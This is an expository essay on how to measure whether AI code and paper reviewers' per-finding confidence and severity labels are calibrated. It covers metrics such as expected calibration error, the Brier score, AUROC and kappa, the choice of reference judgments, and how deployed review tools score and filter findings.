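# Calibration of Per-Issue Confidence and Severity in AI Code and Paper Review

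## What would it mean for a confidence or severity label to be accurate?

Large language models now review code changes and research papers and list possible problems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (code changes submitted for review before merging) a day by October 2025. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon et al., *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). Such a reviewer may label each problem with its confidence that the problem is real and how severe the problem would be. People use these labels to decide which problems to read first, and software uses them to decide which to show.

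Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's reviewing tool, includes a sample comment about a flaw in a login system that leaves a session open if the user logs out just as the program is renewing their login token. The comment is tagged "Important", the tool's highest level. It has no probability attached, but suppose the reviewer had added one of 90%.

Kim and colleagues reproduce an AI reviewer's criticism of a paper's method for simulating molecules. The method repeatedly solves a matrix equation that breaks down when some of its inputs become nearly redundant, and the reviewer objected that neither the text nor the submitted code guards against this. It called the omission "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail", which amounts to a high severity. Suppose the reviewer's confidence in this criticism was 50%.

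A *finding* is one flaw that a reviewer flags, tied to one place or claim. We treat each flaw separately because a single paragraph of review can contain three complaints, only one of which is right. *Confidence* is the probability that the finding is real. The reviewer may state it in words or numbers, or developers may compute it, for example from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable, and that a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Severity* is how much harm the flaw does if it is real.

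### Real, and important if real

A severity label can be accurate only if the reported problem exists. If another part of the program already prevents the logout problem, no session stays open, and there is no correct answer to whether the bug is critical or minor. Kim and colleagues followed this order in the form on which 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers. A scientist first marked a criticism correct or incorrect. Only correct criticisms were rated for significance, and only those with at least marginal significance were judged on whether the reviewer had supplied enough evidence. Similarly, *Use Claude Security* lists reasons a developer can give for dismissing a finding from Anthropic's security scanner, including "false positive" (the flaw doesn't exist) and "accepted risk" (the flaw exists, but the company accepts it).

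The reviewer has to assign a severity before anyone has checked the flaw, so a label of "critical" means the flaw would be critical if it were real. A reviewer can therefore give a finding a 10% chance of being real and label it critical without contradiction.

It also follows that "probably real" and "probably real and important" are different probabilities:

$$P(\text{real and important}) = P(\text{real}) \times P(\text{important} \mid \text{real})$$

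Anthropic's documentation has a second sample finding, tagged "Nit", about a function that silently returns 0 when it receives malformed input. A nit is a correct finding too minor to hold up a change or a paper. If the reviewer is 95% sure that the function behaves this way, and there is a 10% chance that it matters if it does, the probability that the finding is both real and important is 9.5%. For a finding that is only 50% likely to be real, but 80% likely to matter if it is, that probability is 40%, much higher than the nit's even though the finding is less likely to be real.

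Users of AI reviewers often want the product of confidence and severity. Trębacz and colleagues observe that a technically correct style comment can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a private research notebook. In the human evaluation of their code reviewer, they counted incorrect comments and high-impact comments separately.

Developers don't always specify which probability they want. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide to running its Codex reviewer on one's own infrastructure, uses an output format that gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 1 and, in the main version, a priority from 0 to 3. The sample prompt includes instructions to prioritise severe issues and avoid nits, but neither the prompt nor the format defines the confidence score for each finding. A model could reasonably report either the probability that the flaw exists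 or the probability that it is worth raising. If a researcher assumes the wrong one, part of the measured error will come from that mismatch.

### One hundred findings

Suppose a reviewer has produced 100 findings and someone has since established which are real (in practice, experts often disagree about this).

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
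| 50% | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The labels put the two groups in the right order, but both labels are 20 points too high. This reviewer therefore has some *ranking ability*, meaning that real findings tend to get higher scores than false ones, but poor *calibration*, meaning agreement between the labels and the outcomes. If a reviewer is calibrated, about 80% of the findings it labels 80% are real.

Calibration is a property of a batch of findings, not of any single finding. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its labels which answers are wrong.

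The usual summary number is *expected calibration error*. Sort the findings into $M$ bins by stated confidence. In each bin $B_m$, take the gap between the share of findings that are real and the average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size out of the total $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{real}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For the 100 findings this is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.20.

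The bins are a compromise. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) define perfect calibration as an exact match between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level between 0 and 1, which they say finite samples can only approximate. Small bins are also noisy. With 40 findings, an observed share of 30% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, so a study of this size could detect a 20-point error in the lower group but not a 5-point one.

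Expected calibration error also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. In the example, average confidence is 74% and 54% of the findings are real. The difference is 20 points, the same as the calibration error, because both labels are too high. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that the overconfidence gap also closely matched the calibration error in three models that estimated whether generated code was secure, because the models consistently erred towards "secure". But if 32 of the 40 findings at 50% had been real instead of 12, average confidence and the share of real findings would both be 74%, a gap of zero, while the calibration error would be 0.24. If a researcher had then put both groups into one wide bin, the calibration error would be zero too. This is an extreme case of a known weakness, the dependence of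 the result on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A real finding labeled 90% adds 0.01 to the total, a false one labeled 90% adds 0.81, and any finding labeled 50% adds 0.25. For 42 real and 18 false findings at 90%, plus 40 findings at 50%, the total is 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25 = 25, or 0.25 per finding.

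The natural baseline for the score of 0.25 is a reviewer that assigns every finding the same confidence, equal to the overall share of findings that are real. If that share is $p$, the baseline scores $p(1-p)$, here 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The reviewer with two levels of confidence therefore does slightly worse than one that assigns 54% to every finding. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025), which tests whether models can predict which lines of generated code need repair, reports this comparison as a *skill score*, the fractional improvement over the baseline. For the 100 findings, the skill score is about −0.006.

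That seems harsh on labels which plainly carry information. The explanation is that the Brier score adds up several things. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and for the example the sum is

$$0.25 = 0.04 - 0.0384 + 0.2484$$

The 0.04 is the penalty for labels that are 20 points off (0.2 squared). The 0.0384 is the credit for separating a group that is 70% real from one that is 30% real. The 0.2484 is the baseline, the score for labeling every finding with the overall share that are real, and it depends only on the mix of real and false findings. The penalty and credit nearly cancel, so the Brier score is 0.25, close to the baseline. Subtracting 20 points from every label would reduce the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.21 without changing the order of the findings.

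The lazy reviewer has a calibration error of zero. Gros and Devanbu call this failure "bucket collapse", and it is a good reason to distrust a low calibration error reported without any other measure.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking ability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct item has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 findings it is about 0.69, counting ties as half a win. Shifting every confidence score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for models' self-reported confidence, which is often on the wrong scale.

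Confidence scores with an AUROC near 0.7 help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but removing errors with them also removes many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that answers factual questions with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also withholds 52% of the correct ones.

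A reviewer faces the same trade when its developers set a *threshold*, the score a finding must reach before anyone sees it. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall* is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports. Report all 100 findings and precision is 54%. Set the threshold at 90% and only the first group survives: precision rises to 70%, and 12 of the 54 real flaws vanish along with 28 false alarms. The 20-point error in the labels makes no difference to which findings survive. It would matter to a developer who saw "90%" and expected nine in ten to be real. (Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what misses and false alarms cost.)

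Calculating recall also requires the total number of flaws in the code, because flaws the reviewer never noticed have no label. If the code had 90 flaws, raising the threshold would lower recall from 60% to 47%. Calibration and AUROC cover only the findings the reviewer made, so they would be the same whether the code had 54 flaws or 500.

Precision also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose 21 of the 42 real findings in the top group are important. If only important findings counted as successes, the group's precision would be 35%, and a label of 90% would look 55 points too high rather than 20.

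### The reviewer's severity against an expert's

A severity label is accurate if it matches the level an expert gives the same flaw, since severity has no such frequency to check against. Suppose an expert rates the 54 real findings on a three-level scale, leaving out the 46 false ones because they have no severity.

| Reviewer's level | Expert: critical | Expert: major | Expert: minor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
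| Critical | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Major | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Minor | 1 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 24 | 54 |

The reviewer and the expert agree on 29 of the 54 flaws (the diagonal). The reviewer over-rates 18 (the 8, 4 and 6 above the diagonal) and under-rates 7. The expert rates only a third of the reviewer's "critical" flaws as critical. Over-rating a flaw wastes somebody's time, but a busy developer will probably skip the one critical flaw in the "minor" row.

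Some of the 29 agreements would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that. With $p_o$ the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if both parties kept their overall proportions but assigned levels at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is 0.54, $p_e$ is 0.33, and kappa is 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A reviewer that labeled every issue minor would agree with the expert on 24 of the 54 but have a kappa of 0.

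Plain kappa treats a critical-versus-minor disagreement as no worse than a critical-versus-major one. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, and gives 0.43 for the same table because most of the disagreements are one level apart. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) reports both kinds for pairs of experts who graded 90 AI-written paper reviews on a five-point quality scale. Weighted kappa was 0.73, with 96.7% of pairs within one point. Plain kappa was 0.64 after the researchers collapsed the scale to "deficient" or "not deficient". Neither version shows whether a reviewer tends to over-rate or under-rate flaws, which is reason enough to print the table. Swapping its rows and columns, so that the reviewer under-rates 18 flaws and over-rates 7, leaves both kappas unchanged.

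None of this helps if the two scales measure different things, and "severity" has several meanings. Anthropic's code reviewer defines "Important" as a bug that the author should fix before merging, and lets each team narrow or widen the definition. Its third tag, "Pre-existing", indicates where a bug came from, not how harmful it is. Anthropic's security scanner rates a flaw by how easily an attacker could exploit it in that code base, so the same type of database attack is High if it lets a logged-in attacker read and change data, and Medium if it exposes only a few harmless fields. The size of a change doesn't indicate its severity either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line edit that looked routine but that the tool correctly flagged as critical, because it would have broken authentication for a live service.

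In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use "severity" in yet another sense, mostly to describe how glaring an error is. They plant subtle, clear and blatant errors in real papers. For general issues, a typo is subtle, a mismatch between methods and results is clear, and an abstract that contradicts the body is blatant. The levels are comparable within one type of error but not across types. They report that detection rises with severity, which mostly means that more glaring errors are caught more often. A subtle error in a key equation could do more damage to a paper than a blatant one in a footnote.

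### Confidence in the whole review

Conference review forms have long asked for a confidence score, but that score applies to the review as a whole, unlike the one defined above. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) has language models return one confidence number with each review's text and rating. In *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, 282 reviews have an average confidence of 3.78, and over half give a 4. A 4 describes how comfortable the reviewer felt judging the paper, so it can't show which of the listed weaknesses is doubtful.

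OpenAI's format for Codex gives each finding a confidence score and gives the overall verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", a separate one. These scores can differ widely and both be accurate. Suppose a reviewer has three independent findings at 60% confidence each, and any one of them would make the patch incorrect. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, so the reviewer should be nearly sure that the patch is incorrect even though it is unsure of each finding.

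Verdicts are also an unreliable standard to score against. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviews can also make the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems, so a study that found the 94% accurate would still leave the three 60% labels untested.

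## How do researchers decide whether a flagged flaw is real and important?

The example of 100 findings assumed that someone had established which ones were real. The evidence used to establish this is the *reference judgment*, and choosing it poorly can make accurate labels look badly wrong.

Suppose a reviewer posts ten comments on a pull request, and the researchers know of one bug in it. One comment identifies that bug, five describe other real flaws, and four are false. Researchers who count only the first comment as correct will report a precision of 10%, when the actual precision is 60%.

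The error carries over to the confidence labels. If the reviewer gave every comment 60%, it was perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident by 50 points when scored against the known bug alone. The error also lowers measured ranking ability. Suppose the reviewer instead gave 80% to the six real comments and 30% to the four false ones. Every real comment then ranks above every false one, so AUROC is 1. If only the known bug counts, the comment that found it ties with five real comments that the researchers count as false, and AUROC drops to 0.72.

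Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in *PROBE*. They took 20 open-source code bases from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code, a few files at a time. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on the list. Yet a panel of *LLM judges* (language models that score another model's findings) confirmed about 85% of the findings sampled from nine of the models as valid. The judges were told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings where both reached a decision, with a kappa of 0.77.

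Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the old bugs over five to ten years. Even a perfect tool, one that listed exactly those bugs, would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

Researchers mostly rely on five kinds of reference judgment:

| Reference judgment | What it can measure | How it distorts calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
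| Planted errors | Recall of the planted errors | Real flaws that nobody planted count as false, so confidence looks too high |
| Bugs known from later fixes | Recall of bugs that maintainers fixed | Real flaws that nobody has fixed count as false, so confidence looks too high |
| What developers did | Whether a comment led to a change | Postponed flaws count as false, and convenient changes count as successes |
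| Expert ratings | Precision and severity | Experts' mistakes make accurate labels look too extreme |
| LLM judges | Precision and severity, cheaply | Depends on the judge and its prompt |

### Planted errors and known bugs

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants 150 errors, written by a language model, in 30 pieces of work. Recall is easy to calculate because the number of planted errors is known. The paper also reports precision, but it counts any finding that matches no planted error as false, even if the finding correctly identifies a defect that was already there. The reported precision is therefore best read as a lower bound. How much it understates the true precision depends on how many flaws the material already had. A short program that someone has checked carefully may have none, while a real code base or research paper has plenty.

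Discarding the unmatched findings doesn't help. The findings that remain are all real, and a test of confidence needs false ones as well.

Whoever plants an error can also record how severe it is. In this study, the model that wrote the errors recorded their severity when it planted them, and no independent annotator checked those records. Scoring a severity label against them therefore measures agreement with that model's severity ratings.

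Bugs that maintainers later fixed occurred naturally, which is an advantage, but a list of them is just as incomplete. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) therefore reports only how many of the known problems each reviewer found, and gives no precision figure. Tests can also be incomplete. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a flag on code that passes its tests may still be correct, since the tests may not exercise the flagged behaviour.

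*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) handles this better. Each of its pull requests has one known defect, but a comment that misses the defect can still count as a "valid suggestion" rather than "noise". In the ten-comment example, this method would credit the reviewer with finding the bug and give the reviewer a separate usefulness rate of 60%. However, somebody has to judge the other nine comments. A valid suggestion can also be a point about style, so "useful" is broader than "describes a real flaw".

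Lists of known bugs can also include entries that aren't bugs. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their known bugs by hand and rejected 12. An LLM audit of the same 100 rejected 17, including only six of those 12.

A fix is some evidence that a bug is important, because a maintainer thought it worth the time. The lack of a fix may also be evidence that a bug is unimportant. Paina and colleagues argue that the bugs maintainers fix reflect their priorities. If maintainers had merely run out of time, they say, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones, but the types differ. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 19% of the models' findings but 10% of maintainers' fixes. Code that fails to handle a supported kind of input makes up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

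This argument rules out one explanation, but maintainers may still not know about the bugs, as Paina and colleagues also mention. People tend to discover bugs when software fails, whereas these models mostly read code, so people and models would find different types of bug even if maintainers cared about all of them equally. If a flaw hasn't been fixed, that is weak evidence that it is unimportant and even weaker evidence that it isn't real.

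### What the developer did with the comment

The developer who wrote a pull request knows the project better than an outside expert does, and the code-hosting site GitHub keeps a public record of what developers do after a review. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to score 18 review tools on about 500,000 pull requests. An LLM judge lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer later addressed, then matches the two lists. A suggestion without a match counts as a false positive.

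This method confuses whether a comment is correct with how easy it is to act on. A developer might fix a misleading variable name right away but leave a real design flaw for a later pull request, and the method would miss that later fix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a suggestion the developer valued but didn't act on gets the same score as a wrong one. A mistaken comment can also get credit if the developer adds a harmless check just to satisfy it. If serious flaws take longer to fix, a reviewer's accurate "critical" labels will look worse than its accurate "minor" ones.

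More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the tool's review. This could mean that the review was useless or that nobody read it, so the researchers exclude these pull requests, along with some others, and keep 41% of the data. The filter is sensible for comparing tools, but it will change the share of suggestions that developers act on. That matters for calibration, which depends on the actual share of findings that are real, not just on which tool has more of them.

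As a check, experts assessed 150 of the comments without seeing how the developer had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 tools, the ones that experts found more accurate also tended to have more of their suggestions acted on, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This is decent evidence that developer action can rank tools. It doesn't establish that a developer's response to one comment reveals whether that comment was right, which is what a study of per-finding confidence needs. (Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.)

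Wang and Smith, in *The Verification Stack*, use a similar measure for the review bot made by their company, OpenHands. They define precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that end up in the merged code, and count a pull request with no suggestions as having 100% precision. Suppose a bot makes no suggestions on half of all pull requests, and developers adopt 40% of its suggestions on each of the rest. Its average precision per pull request would be 70%. OpenHands also offers an agent that automatically fixes whatever the reviewer flags. If a team uses that agent, adoption no longer shows that a person agreed with the suggestion.

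### How far experts agree that a finding is real

An expert who rates each finding can judge both whether it is real and how much it matters, but experts disagree with one another. Experts can also list a program's flaws in advance, but they miss some. Zhang and colleagues compared the tools' comments with an expert list of 136 issues and found 41 groups of concerns that at least three tools had raised but the list lacked.

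In the study of Nature-family papers by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kappa is so low because nearly all the items are correct. Both scientists accepted 743 items, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. On average, then, a scientist called 89% of the items correct. Two people who gave out that verdict at random, at that rate, would agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). The scientists did only a little better:

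$$\kappa = \frac{0.858 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} = 0.28$$

Kim and colleagues prefer an alternative called *Gwet's AC1*. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of agreement by luck. With two categories, and $q$ the average share of items that the raters call correct, that estimate is $2q(1-q)$, or 0.197 here:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.858 - 0.197}{1 - 0.197} = 0.82$$

As one category comes to dominate, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises and AC1's falls. AC1 assumes that raters who nearly always give the same verdict are mostly recognising clear cases, not guessing. If so, the scientists' verdicts are highly reproducible overall.

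But AC1 doesn't show that they agree about which criticisms are false. Both scientists rejected only 36 (22%) of the 165 items that at least one of them rejected. If one scientist rejected an item, there was a 36% chance that the other did too. A confidence label is supposed to pick out false findings, so the low kappa is a legitimate concern for studying calibration, not just a statistical quirk.

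Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told scientists to choose "Not Correct" if they had even slight doubt, including about whether the criticism was clearly stated. The scientists also had no training session. Agreement was higher on AI-written criticisms (kappa 0.47) than on human-written ones (kappa 0.12).

Experts' mistakes distort measured calibration even when they favour neither verdict. Suppose an expert is wrong about a random 10% of findings. If a reviewer gives each finding in a group a 90% chance of being real, and 90% of them are, the expert will accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the reviewer correctly gives the findings in another group a 10% chance, the expert will accept 18%. The reviewer's confidence will look too extreme at both ends even though it is perfectly calibrated.

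### Why no severity label can score 100%

Experts agree much less about importance. When two scientists both accepted a criticism, they rated it "significant", "marginally significant" or "not significant". They gave the same rating to 445 of 743 such criticisms (59.9%). Kappa was 0.31 and AC1 was only 0.44, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the disagreement.

This limits what any severity label can achieve. On the 445 items where the scientists agree, a label can match both of them. On the other 298 it can match at most one. The best possible average agreement with a scientist is therefore

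$$\frac{445 + 298/2}{743} = 80\%$$

A flawless reviewer would seem to get a fifth of its severity levels wrong, and its score would fall below 80% if it ever chose a level that neither scientist chose. In the 54-flaw example in the previous section, the reviewer's kappa with the expert was also 0.31. That would be a poor result if experts agreed closely with each other, but about as good as a second expert's if they agreed as little as these scientists.

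Researchers could instead ask a model to predict how experts' judgments will split, so that disputed findings are labeled as disputed. Kim and colleagues tried a version of this by asking LLM judges to predict which of ten joint outcomes the two scientists' judgments would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 44.3% of items, GPT-5.4 on 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29.0%. Always predicting the most common outcome, in which both scientists accept the criticism but disagree about its significance, would have scored 32.8%.

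### LLM judges

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings, and using a model instead could save much of that time. The same three judges matched one scientist's verdicts on correctness for 82% to 88% of the items, close to the 85.8% agreement between scientists. This is little reassurance that a model can do the job, because a judge that called every item correct would match the average scientist on 89%.

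As a judge, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and ten of those 13 were AI-written. In one of the ten, an AI reviewer objected that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, citing a real problem with data that records only proportions. GPT-5.4 accepted the objection even though the method included a correction for this problem. It also rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, 29 of them human-written. A judge that too readily accepts confident technical criticisms from other models will make an AI reviewer's high confidence seem more justified than it is.

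Adding more judges may not fix this. On significance, agreement (AC1) was 0.83 to 0.88 between pairs of judges but only 0.43 to 0.55 between judges and scientists. The judges share a standard that differs from the scientists', so their agreement with one another shows that the scoring is repeatable but doesn't show that it is correct.

Code review looks similar. Pereira and colleagues had three developers sort 60 comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions and noise. The developers' pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their majority on 71.7% of the comments, but matched all three developers on only 28.3%. The researchers conclude that the model can justifiably replace a single developer once the cost of human labour is counted. That conclusion depends on the allowance their test gives the model for being cheaper. With an allowance of 0.2 or less,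 the model didn't qualify to replace any of the three.

Three models judged the same set of comments, which GPT-5-mini had written on 174 pull requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37% of the comments useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 75%, and GPT-5.4 rated 96%. If GPT-5-mini had given every comment a 75% chance of being useful, it would have looked overconfident by 38 percentage points under DeepSeek's ratings, perfectly calibrated under Claude's, and underconfident by 21 points under GPT-5.4's.

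The wording of the prompt matters about as much. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of another set of comments useful under a prompt the researchers call "balanced", and 35% under one they call "lenient". The names are misleading because only the balanced prompt restricts the "noise" label to comments that are really annoying or unhelpful.

The three judges assessed whether GPT-5-mini's comments had caught the known bug, and their detection rates were within five points of each other. Matching a comment to a described bug is evidently much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar complaint has merit. Matching is enough to measure recall on known bugs, but measuring calibration requires a verdict on every complaint.

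## When a code reviewer says it is confident, is the flaw more likely to be real?

Probably, but it is hard to say by how much. Companies that run AI code reviewers mostly use confidence scores to decide which comments to suppress, and nobody appears to have published the share of a deployed reviewer's findings that were real at each score. The closest substitutes are a yes-or-no filter at ByteDance, whose results can be used to calculate that share for each of its two answers, and a study of a related task, predicting which lines of generated code need editing.

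### Where the score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the reviewer how confident it is. OpenAI's output format for Codex includes the reviewer's stated confidence in every finding, and Paina and colleagues had their bug-hunting agents attach a confidence score to each bug. Its weakness is that the model has just argued that the flaw exists. In their talk *Building uReview, Uber’s Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, Bond and Ketkar (2026) complain that "the model doesn't know that it's wrong" and always claims to be 100% sure.

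Developers can have a second model score the finding instead, or the same model in a fresh session. The scorer may be a general-purpose model with a prompt, as at Anthropic and Uber, or a model trained for the job, as at ByteDance and Atlassian. (CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, got its scores from a reward model, which predicts what human raters would prefer.)

Another way to estimate confidence is to run the reviewer several times and count how often each finding appears. A finding that appears in eight of ten runs gets a confidence of 80%. This takes several times the compute, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded comments describe the same flaw. The percentage measures how often the reviewer reports a finding, which may differ from the chance that the finding is correct. For example, a model that is consistently wrong about how a library works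 will raise the same false alarm in all ten runs.

Finally, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the code) and predicts whether the code is wrong. A probe needs labeled examples and access to the activations, and companies usually don't give that access for their best models. Researchers can instead feed the code to a small open model and probe that model.

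### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 100

Anthropic's code-review plugin for Claude Code, its programming assistant, uses separate scorers. It has more than 438,000 installs. A review goes through five steps:

1. Claude checks whether the pull request needs a review, and skips drafts, trivial changes and anything it has already reviewed.
2. It collects the project's written guidelines and summarises the change.
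3. Several agents review the change in parallel. Some check it against the guidelines, one looks for obvious bugs, and one looks for problems that only the code's history reveals.
4. For each issue the agents raise, a separate scorer gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
5. Claude drops every issue that scores below 80 and reports the rest.

Anthropic describes five reviewing agents on its page for the plugin, while *Code Review Plugin*, a mirrored copy of the plugin's README file, describes four. Both give the same scale and the same default cutoff. The README also attaches a description to five points on the scale. Some of the descriptions cover only whether the issue is real, and others also cover whether it matters:

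| Score | Is it real? | Does it matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "false positive" | – |
| 25 | "might be real" | – |
| 50 | "real" | "minor" |
| 75 | "real" | "important" |
| 100 | "definitely real" | – |

A higher score means the issue is more likely to exist between 0 and 25, but between 50 and 75 it also means the issue is more important. A typo that the scorer is certain about could therefore reasonably be scored either 50, because it is real but minor, or 100, because it is definitely real.

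This makes it impossible to say whether the scores are calibrated. For example, a scorer could give 40 findings a score of 50 without making a mistake. Twenty are nits the scorer was nearly certain about, and 19 of those are real. The other 20 are possible serious bugs with even odds of being real, which also belong at 50 on a scale of confidence, and ten of those are real. Altogether, 29 of the 40 findings (72.5%) are real, so the scorer looks underconfident by 22.5 points. But only the ten serious bugs (25%) are both real and important, so by that standard the same scorer looks overconfident by 25 points.

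Anthropic also couldn't fix this by replacing every score of 50 with 72.5, because the right replacement depends on the mix of nits and doubtful bugs, which differs between projects. If all 40 findings had been nits of the same kind, 38 (95%) would have been real.

The scale makes more sense as a filter. Anthropic wants to suppress both false alarms and nits, and a single cutoff on one number does both. The cutoff of 80 is oddly placed, though, because an issue that fits the description at 75, real and important, is filtered out. The README describes issues at or above 80 as "usually correct" but gives no figures.

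### Confidence and severity in current products

Anthropic's current managed service, also called Code Review, no longer shows a confidence score. According to Anthropic, several agents flag possible problems, and a verification step then checks each one against how the code actually behaves. The service removes duplicates, sorts the remaining findings by severity and posts them with severity tags. A developer can expand a finding to read how Claude verified it.

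Confidence still affects which findings appear. When a developer runs the review command locally, the "low" and "medium" effort settings report only the findings Claude is most confident in, while the higher settings include some it is less sure about. A team can also set separate conditions for confidence and severity, by telling the managed service to report problems in a particular folder only if they are both near-certain and severe. The feedback buttons don't separate the two. A thumbs-down can mean either that a finding was wrong or that it was "noisy", so the number of thumbs-down reactions doesn't measure how many findings were false.

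In OpenAI's guide for running Codex on one's own servers, by contrast, confidence and priority are separate numbers. OpenAI's GitHub script prints both under every comment and applies no cutoff to either, so a developer might see a confidence of 0.4 next to a priority of P1. The GitLab script has no priority field. Neither script's prompt mentions a confidence score for individual findings; only the output format requires one.

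The hosted version of Codex filters issues by severity. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, it posts only P0 and P1 issues on GitHub, and a team that cares about documentation typos can tell Codex to treat them as P1. This filter removes minor issues, but not false alarms that the model has labeled P0.

Because the two numbers are separate, a team that runs OpenAI's script could log the confidence of each finding, ask experts which findings were real, and draw up the missing table of how often findings at each confidence level are real. OpenAI reports that, in tests of whether Codex follows a project's own review rules, reviews with the rules caught 98% of the intended violations, compared with 58.3% without them. The results cover whether Codex finds violations in busy changes, leaves clean code alone, still catches ordinary bugs, and cites the right rule, location and priority,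 but not whether findings with a confidence of 0.9 are real 90% of the time.

### What Uber, Atlassian and ByteDance have measured

Uber's AI reviewer, uReview, checks over 90% of the company's code changes. After one model writes the comments, a second prompt gives each a confidence score, and the system drops comments that score below a threshold (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). Uber sets a different threshold for each type of reviewing assistant, programming language and category of comment, based on developer feedback and its own evaluations. If the score were a calibrated probability, Uber could use one threshold everywhere, unless false alarms or misses mattered more in some categories than in others. The separate thresholds suggest that comments with the same score, such as 0.8, are not all equally likely to be right.

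A review system's accuracy depends partly on which model grades its comments. On a set of code changes with known problems, Uber's best combination used Claude Sonnet 4 to write comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to grade them. Switching only the grader to GPT-4.1 lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.5 points.

Developers who rate uReview's comments mark 75% as useful, and Uber counts 65% as addressed. Both figures are averages over comments that passed the filter, so they don't show how often the suppressed comments were right or whether a comment that scored 0.95 was better than one that barely passed. Bond and Ketkar also report that only about 10% of comments get any feedback. Uber stores each comment's confidence score, category and any developer feedback, so it could tabulate the ratings by confidence level. Experts would still have to check some comments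 before "useful" ratings could be used to measure whether the flaws are real.

Uber also counts valid comments as false positives if they are unimportant in context. Its score, like that of Anthropic's plugin, therefore has to reflect both whether a comment is correct and whether it matters.

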